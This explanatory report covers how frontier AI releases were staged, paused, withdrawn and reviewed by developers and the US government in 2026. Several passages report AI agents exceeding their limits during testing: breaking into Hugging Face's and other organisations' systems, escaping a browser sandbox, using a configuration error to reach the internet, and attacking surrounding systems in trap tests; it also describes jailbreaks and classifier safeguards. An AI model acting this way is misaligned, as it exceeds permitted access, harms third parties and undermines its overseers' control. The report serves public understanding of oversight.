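# How staged and reversible releases of frontier AI models change who governs them

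## What does it mean to stage, pause or reverse the release of an AI model?

In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic took its newest AI model offline three days after launch because of a US government order. That month its competitor OpenAI held back a model from the general public at the government's request.

Both were frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Such a model consists of a very large file of numbers, the parameters or "weights" set by training, and the software that runs it. A developer can publish the file, which lets anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Or it can keep the file on servers and answer requests over the internet, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares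 the second arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer can withdraw access later, just as the building's owner can cancel the card.

A staged release widens access to a model in steps. A pause temporarily halts testing, use or the widening of access. A withdrawal ends access for people who already had it, and a restoration gives it back to them, all at once or in steps.

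Several parties are involved in these decisions. The developer trains the model and usually runs it. Cloud hosts such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry offer it on their platforms. A deployer is an organisation that builds the model into its own work or products, and an end user types the request, perhaps without knowing which model answers. A regulator applies rules about release, a security agency judges whether a model could help an attacker or a hostile state, and a court may have to decide whether the regulator or the agency acted lawfully. Outside evaluators, who may work for a government, a firm or a research group, test the model and its protections and report what they find.

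### The steps of a release, and who can stop the model at each

A model's first users are its developer's staff. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls a model at this stage fully closed and notes that people outside a small group in the company may not even know it exists. The developer can stop the model by shutting down the machines that run it, but anyone else who wants to stop it must first learn that it exists. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that until recently governments learned of new cutting-edge models only when a company announced them or chose to tell officials beforehand. Once a government knows about a model, its orders can apply even inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the June directive barred even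 the company's own foreign employees from accessing the model.

Some developers next give a government early access. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, examines models under voluntary agreements. According to a New York Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft gave such access before President Trump signed an executive order on the subject in June 2026, and Meta was the only holdout. The order set up a voluntary framework. According to The Telegraph India's *Sol searching*, it lets the government review a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. Testers in a voluntary scheme can report a danger and ask for changes or a delay, but they cannot switch the model off because the developer still runs it. Belfield describes a stronger arrangement,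 "release gate regulation", in which a regulator uses independent tests to decide whether a company may deploy a high-risk model, and can demand more tests or protections first.

The next stage is access for trusted partners, the organisations that a developer lets in before the public. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company began in June with a small group whose participation it had shared with the government. The developer can close a partner's account, and the partner can stop using the model. The strength of the developer's control depends on what the partner received. Solaiman points out that people with restricted access can share their screens or passwords with outsiders, and that people who hold the weights can send them on. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but the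 weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began.

General release is the point at which any ordinary customer can use the model, normally as a hosted service. More parties can interrupt access at this step than at any other. The developer can block one account or quickly shut off the whole service. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June and announced the shutdown the same day. A cloud host controls access through its own platform, so when Anthropic restored the model to its own products on 1 July, it could only promise that access through the three cloud hosts would follow as fast as possible. A deployer can disconnect its own product without affecting anyone else's. A government that doesn't control the servers has to ask or order the companies to act.

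A few developers go further and publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Nobody can then stop the model everywhere. The developer can take down its download page and a court can act against a particular person who holds a copy, but the other copies keep working. Shevlane explains that someone who has given away information cannot later revoke it, and that recipients pass it on easily. Solaiman adds that people who download a model can weaken or disable its safety controls, although the largest models need more hardware than most people own, which limits how many can run them. Withdrawing a hosted model can also have less effect if a competing open-weight model has similar enough abilities.

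### What a developer can change after launch

A developer can cut off everyone's access to a hosted model, or make narrower changes. It can independently change who has access, which capabilities it switches on, which safeguards apply and which version runs.

Access is the most obvious of the four. A developer can sort customers by country, type of organisation or record of use, but only by characteristics it can check. The June order concerned foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users, including Americans. It restored access more selectively, starting with a set of US organisations that the government had approved.

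A developer can also leave a customer's account open but remove part of what the model does. Shevlane gives older, simple examples. Google's image-recognition service recognised the faces of only a fixed set of celebrities. With GPT-3, its language model of 2020, OpenAI sorted uses into those it allowed, those it forbade and those it judged case by case. Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale with the June model, which it released as Mythos 5 for a small number of partners in defensive cybersecurity and as Fable 5 for the public. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported at the launch that Fable 5 would not answer requests in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would handle most of them instead.

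Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model. The most important of these are classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's classifiers check an answer as the model produces it and, in higher-risk cases, can pause the output while a larger model reviews the whole conversation to determine whether the user may see it. Suspicious activity can also trigger a review of the account across many conversations, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a security researcher who asks similar individual questions.

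Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and let harmful ones through. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Under Anthropic's classification, a minor jailbreak only gets responses to requests that fall within the margin or are ambiguous, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A company that sells access to a model has an interest in classifying a jailbreak as minor, and its classification alone does not establish how serious a particular case was.

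A developer can tighten a safeguard in days or weeks without retraining the model, because the two are separate. Anthropic did so after the June order. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique that worried officials, but also stops more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Developers can thus tighten safeguards instead of withdrawing a model, but legitimate users then have more requests refused.

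The version is the least visible of the four. The developer decides which model file runs under a product name, and can bring back an older file if a new one causes problems. It can also switch models for a single request, as happens whenever Fable 5 blocks a question and Opus 4.8 answers it. This can be awkward for deployers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check their model names, aliases and fallback settings, since software that automatically adopts the newest model might still be pointing at one that was no longer available.

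### What no one can reverse

A release is reversible if the developer can withdraw access to the model. Switching off a hosted model stops it from answering new requests, but does not undo the effects of earlier use. If an attacker has already used the model to break into a network, for example, withdrawing access does not reverse the break-in.

Users keep the outputs they have saved even after they lose access to a model. This matters most for outputs that can cause harm, such as a list of software vulnerabilities or working code that exploits one of them, because an attacker can still use them. Fable 5 was open to the public for only three days in June, but its developer had no way to retrieve what users had copied.

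Competitors that have copied a model's abilities also keep them after the model is withdrawn. They can do this by training a new model on the existing model's answers, which Shevlane calls model stealing and the industry more often calls distillation. Limits on the number of requests per user make this slower. Anthropic went further with Fable 5, which does not respond to prompts related to distillation, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch. Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, mentions that Anthropic had just accused its competitor Alibaba, a Chinese company, of illegally extracting capabilities from its Claude model.

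Customers also come to depend on a model. National Law Review warned that companies which had already integrated Fable 5 might suffer interruptions even where their American staff would have raised no problem under the order, and that they might have to find every internal tool that called the model and disable or reroute it. Restoring the model does not recover the lost working time, and some customers will have moved elsewhere. Dependence also grows over time, so a withdrawal in the first week disrupts a few early adopters, while the same withdrawal a year later could disrupt whole lines of business. A developer or an official who knows this will hesitate longer before ordering a late withdrawal. The practical argument for staging is that it keeps the number of users and saved outputs small while stopping the model would still undo most of the risk.

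### From GPT-2 to government requests

The argument predates hosted frontier models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. The company admitted that other researchers could reproduce its work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers largely disapproved, and that some saw publicity as the only motive.

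The plan to release the model in stages came afterwards. MIT Technology Review dates the phrase "staged release" to May 2019, when OpenAI revised its position. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) lists the full sequence: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the complete 1.5 billion in November. Between stages, four research institutions studied how readily people believed the unreleased versions' text, how extremists might use it, what biases it carried and whether software could detect it. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could still change its plan to publish the full model.

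When OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of generated text out of 10. The scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest, and OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to go ahead. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 generate propaganda for any of four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company thought a practical system might need to catch 99.9% or more.

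It is hard to say how much the nine months of delay achieved. The lack of observed misuse is equally consistent with the delay having worked and with the model being too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI's monitors watched public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out misuse by states or skilled criminals. By August, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The release was staged but not reversible, because OpenAI published weights at each stage. If the August version had proved harmful, the company could have withheld the November one, but it could not have recalled what people had already downloaded.

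OpenAI had also picked its own testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board", partly so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing early access.

Shevlane objected to staging GPT-2's release by model size. The smaller versions were worse at everything, so limiting size was a very crude way to hold back the dangerous uses. He doubted that any partial publication could do better, and gave the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had all of it. His alternative, structured access, keeps the model with the developer, with rules on who may use it and for what, and barriers against modifying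 or copying it. He anticipated the complaint that this concentrates power in a few companies, and answered that regulators or independent bodies could set the terms of access. He added that publishing weights gives users individual freedom but no collective say over how others behave. His answer holds only if someone outside the company actually sets the terms.

Solaiman's gradient ranks release options from fully closed to fully open. Between them, in order of increasing openness, are gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable weights. A fully open release also makes the training data and other components public. The more open a release is, the better outside researchers can examine the model and the harder it is to control misuse. She found that, in releases from 2018 to 2022, large companies had mostly become more closed since GPT-2, particularly with their more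 powerful language models. She treats staged release as one position on the scale, but in 2026 it looks more like a movement along the scale, which may stop before publication or reverse.

In 2019 OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, whereas developers now stage a release mainly by customer and by safeguard, and the underlying model may be the same at every step. Officials' main worry about misuse has shifted from fake text to cyberattacks. Timetables are also shorter. In June 2026 OpenAI expected to go from its first partners to general release within weeks, and said it did not want this kind of government process to become the long-term default. The largest change is in who decides. OpenAI consulted widely about GPT-2 and then made the decision itself. The order to Anthropic was, according to National Law Review, the first known use of US export control powers against a particular frontier model.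 Shevlane had noted in 2022 that structured access gives control to the developer "or those regulating the developer". Anthropic offered its model through a hosted service, which is designed to let a company withdraw access it has granted, so the government could order Anthropic to shut the service.

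## How do developers stage and halt releases on their own?

Governments intervened in two releases in June 2026, but in most cases the developer alone decides when to release a model, to whom, and whether to halt the release. The largest developers have written policies for these decisions, which researchers usually call frontier safety frameworks. In them, a company names the dangerous abilities it tests for and explains what it will do if it finds them. The policies began as voluntary promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis of Anthropic's policy, they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

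### From a test result to a release decision

A developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could help cause severe harm, and tests its new models against it. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. Senior staff decide whether those safeguards are good enough. That decision determines who may use the model and which functions each group gets.

The highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach it. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI then requires stronger safeguards during the model's development as well as before its release.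 These must stop malicious users from getting this kind of help and contain harmful actions that the model takes without any malicious user involved. The definition leaves a lot to judgement, since OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many" and which ones are well protected.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, contains four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could commit serious sabotage. The fourth covers automated research, especially research on AI itself. For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to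 do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plan for the lower weapons threshold includes classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, and protection against theft of the weights. The policy has no threshold for cyberattack abilities, although those abilities led Anthropic to restrict its most powerful models in 2026.

Anthropic says its experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues comment on. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on the assessment and on any deployment that depends on it. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks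 anyway. The reports come out every three to six months rather than with each launch, but Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Outside reviewers can publish criticism of a Risk Report but can't block a release.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a firmer rule about stopping. The first version, from September 2023, grouped its required protections into AI Safety Levels. GovAI explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress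 outpaced its safety procedures.

On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which does not include that commitment. The company argued that overall risk depends on every developer. If one stops to improve its safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

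The policy still requires Anthropic to delay a model in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and it must delay until its own are at least as good. The policy requires no delay when a less careful competitor is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change.

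In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which the version history describes as a clarification (Anthropic, 2026). The clause permits a pause but does not require one, and Anthropic could have paused without it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the February rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that flexibility was the new version's basic design principle. The old pledge was not a guarantee, though, because Anthropic was able to remove it as soon as it looked likely to matter.

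### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Less than two months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic held back a model from general release anyway. At the start of April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company's reason, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, was that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A general release would have given attackers and defenders this ability on the same day. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme as a head start for the defenders.

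The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* also counts more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, which fits Engadget's total of nearly 50 partners. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more. Partners were to use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic chose and invited the partners, but the White House at one point refused to let the programme expand.

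Anyone without an invitation could only read about the model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and test results, the first it had published for a model it was not selling. Outside researchers without access could not check those results.

Anthropic did not plan to make this model generally available, but it wanted ordinary customers to be able to use models of the same class eventually. It did this in June with Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos 5. Access to the less restricted line remained narrow. On its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic still describes access to the intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, as limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

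The delay probably hurt Anthropic commercially. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had likely given up a good part of a lead of several months. That is his own estimate, but it is some evidence that a developer will accept a commercial loss without being ordered to. The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't explain the decision, because it has no cyber threshold, and its changelog mentions no removal of one since version 3.0. The policy therefore gave no basis for predicting the delay, and nobody can use it to make Anthropic hold back its next model.

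### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra followed its written framework more closely. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved the isolation of its training machines and expanded its monitoring. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

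On 7 August, OpenAI announced a second problem. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had concluded the night before, after several days of tests, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both problems as reasons for stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. OpenAI held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, until their training environment met new security requirements. It restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental ones.

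Meanwhile, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities in its attacks. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

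In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident to test whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. The announcement gives no passing score, so readers can't tell why 91.5% was enough, or whether 85% would have been. Classifiers and account monitoring should catch some of the requests that the model fails to refuse, and how many they catch matters as much as the refusal rate.

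OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. A small group of testers got the strongest cyber functions, and defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other customers got a more restricted version. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In ChatGPT, a user might be able to review the flagged action and continue, while a task sent through the API would stop. The Critical label therefore delayed Astra and changed who got which functions, but did not prevent its release.

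On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Four weeks earlier it had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to behave as its developers intend. Evidently, developers can infer little about a new version from good results for the previous one.

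Google also staged its newest model by customer. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, as 9to5Google reported.

### Pauses in training, October to December 2026

Two of the later pauses were in training, which is much harder for outsiders to observe than a release. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

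Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails.

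Anthropic also postponed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve, as Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports. It introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model in research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Smaller research projects continued, and the company was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring.

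Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the actual one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month before the headlines appeared, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October ahead of its stock market debut. It had also kept releasing products, with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 coming out on 9 November. Tech Trenches nevertheless believes that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk under securities law, and this makes the prospectus the best outside evidence for a voluntary safety measure.

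### How much the written policies promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its own decisions. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the passages that supported it and their reasoning. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

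By their standard, a company should commit to pausing development or deployment whenever it can't achieve the safeguards that a threshold calls for. Most companies instead write about pausing with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and leave it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept. This weakens any pause clause, because if a company never specified how much risk was too much, outsiders can't show that it should have stopped. Independent checks inside the companies were also scarce. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail anything like a dedicated executive risk officer.

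The scores measure what companies have put in writing, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ and that scoring involves judgement. Their standard comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, and another group might weight the criteria differently. The study also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the top score went to a version that still contained the pledge to pause. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies that judge their risks relative to those of competitors could end up lowering standards together.

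### Knowledge and speed against commercial pressure

The main argument for leaving these decisions to developers is that they know the most and can act the fastest. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion. It had the model, the training environment and records of earlier incidents, and could redesign its safeguards while it continued testing. An outside body would have needed to get much of this information from OpenAI before it could start. Developers also don't have to prove a danger to a court before they stop, so Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview on its own judgement of what the model might do.

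However, the same company earns the revenue from a launch and judges whether the launch is safe. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, and its investors expect growth. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, but this is weak evidence that investors reward caution because, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. A six-week delay to a model that customers had not yet seen is also a milder test than withdrawing the company's main product would be.

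Developers can also change their thresholds as their models approach them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. It reworded the threshold in April and revised it again in July. Under the July text, AI that makes research dramatically faster does not cross the threshold if overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. That may be a sensible clarification of a concept that is hard to measure, and the timing does not show that Anthropic was trying to avoid its own rule. Anthropic publishes its changes, so others can criticise them, but no outsider had to agree to any of these revisions.

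Crossing the threshold is no longer a remote possibility. Anthropic would cross it if, for example, AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit evaluator, examine internal data and interview staff. In the autumn, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to AI itself. This estimate covers a narrower set of abilities and uses a different baseline, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer will decide when it has.

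Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He does not think voluntary commitments are enough and wants legally enforceable standards.

A legal requirement tied to launch would still miss harm that models cause before launch. According to KTVU, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed between July and September 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. The companies were measuring what the models could do, which they need to know before deciding on a release. Company policies partly address risks before public release. OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models apply during development, and Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some models that only its staff use. But protections inside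 a company can be weaker than those on its products. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The agents in the test ran without those safeguards, which an inspection of the products before launch would not have shown.

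## What does US government review before a launch involve?

The voluntary US review of powerful models is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Critics on the left and the right doubt that a large developer could comfortably refuse to take part. The administration has declined to publish the framework for carrying out the order. Much of what outsiders know about the review therefore comes from unnamed sources.

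### The testing agreements that came first

The government was already testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have submitted them since 2024 under agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that includes CAISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, explains that NIST was to receive each company's major new models both before and after public release. The agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results and did not cover the other frontier developers.

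Some of those developers joined later. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements on national security testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a notice cited in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). That week the James Madison Institute, a think tank wary of regulation, took up a suggestion by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers could agree to give CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. This would give the government time to spot threats and coordinate a response. The institute argued that it needed no new law.

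CAISI can warn the developer and other agencies about what it finds, but it can't order changes or a delay. Publishing its findings would give it some influence, since customers and investors could read them. But the centre has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and in August Congress began asking why. A developer that disagrees with CAISI therefore doesn't risk bad publicity from it. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security, so the department could act on a serious finding.

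The centre is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. A director appointed in April lasted days, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as acting director. Its name recently changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre was becoming more closely connected to the White House, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will let politics shape the centre's findings, while others expect it to bring the centre more attention and money.

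### What the order contains

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, share the lead. NIST is only one of the bodies they must consult.

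Section 3(a) requires a classified benchmarking process, meaning a secret set of tests and a threshold that separates ordinary models from "covered frontier models". The NSA Director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored or how far it was from the threshold.

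The tests cover only advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition. The order also decides coverage one model at a time, which Americans for Responsible Innovation had advised against in May. The group recommended choosing which developers to cover instead, because a system's abilities come partly from its computing power and its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. A model could fall below the threshold when officials test it and exceed it a month later with better tools, and Section 3 has no rule for when to retest it.

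Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), developers can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property requirements apply to that access, along with protections against misuse by insiders. Developers can also work with officials to select the trusted partners. The stated aim is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. An earlier section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such models.

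Under the order, the 30 days come before trusted partners get access. News reports often place them before public release instead, including O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order* and Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The order refers to "other" trusted partners, which implies that the government is the first. It doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts or set a deadline for general release, so a model can be delayed for more than 30 days.

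The order also doesn't describe a pass or a fail. Officials get time to examine the model, but section 3 doesn't specify what happens if they find a serious problem on the 29th day. The developer can delay the launch, add safeguards or go ahead.

Section 3 cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release an AI model, under section 3(c). This protection applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever powers other laws give to government departments. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right that a company could enforce against the government in court, so a developer could not sue based on the order alone if officials kept it waiting for longer than 30 days.

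An earlier version of the order allowed up to 90 days. Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, then signed the shorter version less than two weeks later. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework*, a legal note from Mondaq, describes the 30-day window as a narrowed replacement for the longer one. A commentary in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* found the signed text otherwise almost identical to the leaked draft and considered the concession very small. The commentator thought the order was a mistake that prepared the ground for licensing. But 60 fewer days is a considerable concession to a developer that hopes to launch every few months, even if the reviewers' powers barely changed.

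### A timetable for an imaginary model

Suppose a developer finishes a covered model early in 2027 and uses the full 30 days. The dates below are invented, and the last column shows which steps come from the order and which are assumptions.

| Date in 2027 | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer asks whether its model is covered. | Section 3(b)(i) |
| 18 January | After classified tests, the NSA Director designates the model as covered. | Section 3(a); the two-week wait is an assumption |
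| 1 February | The government gets access to the model. | Section 3(b)(ii) |
| 15 February | The developer and officials settle the list of trusted partners. | Section 3(b)(iii); the order sets no deadline |
| 3 March | The 30 days end and trusted partners get access. | Section 3(b)(ii) |
| 31 March | Any ordinary customer can use the model. | The developer's own plan; the order sets no date |

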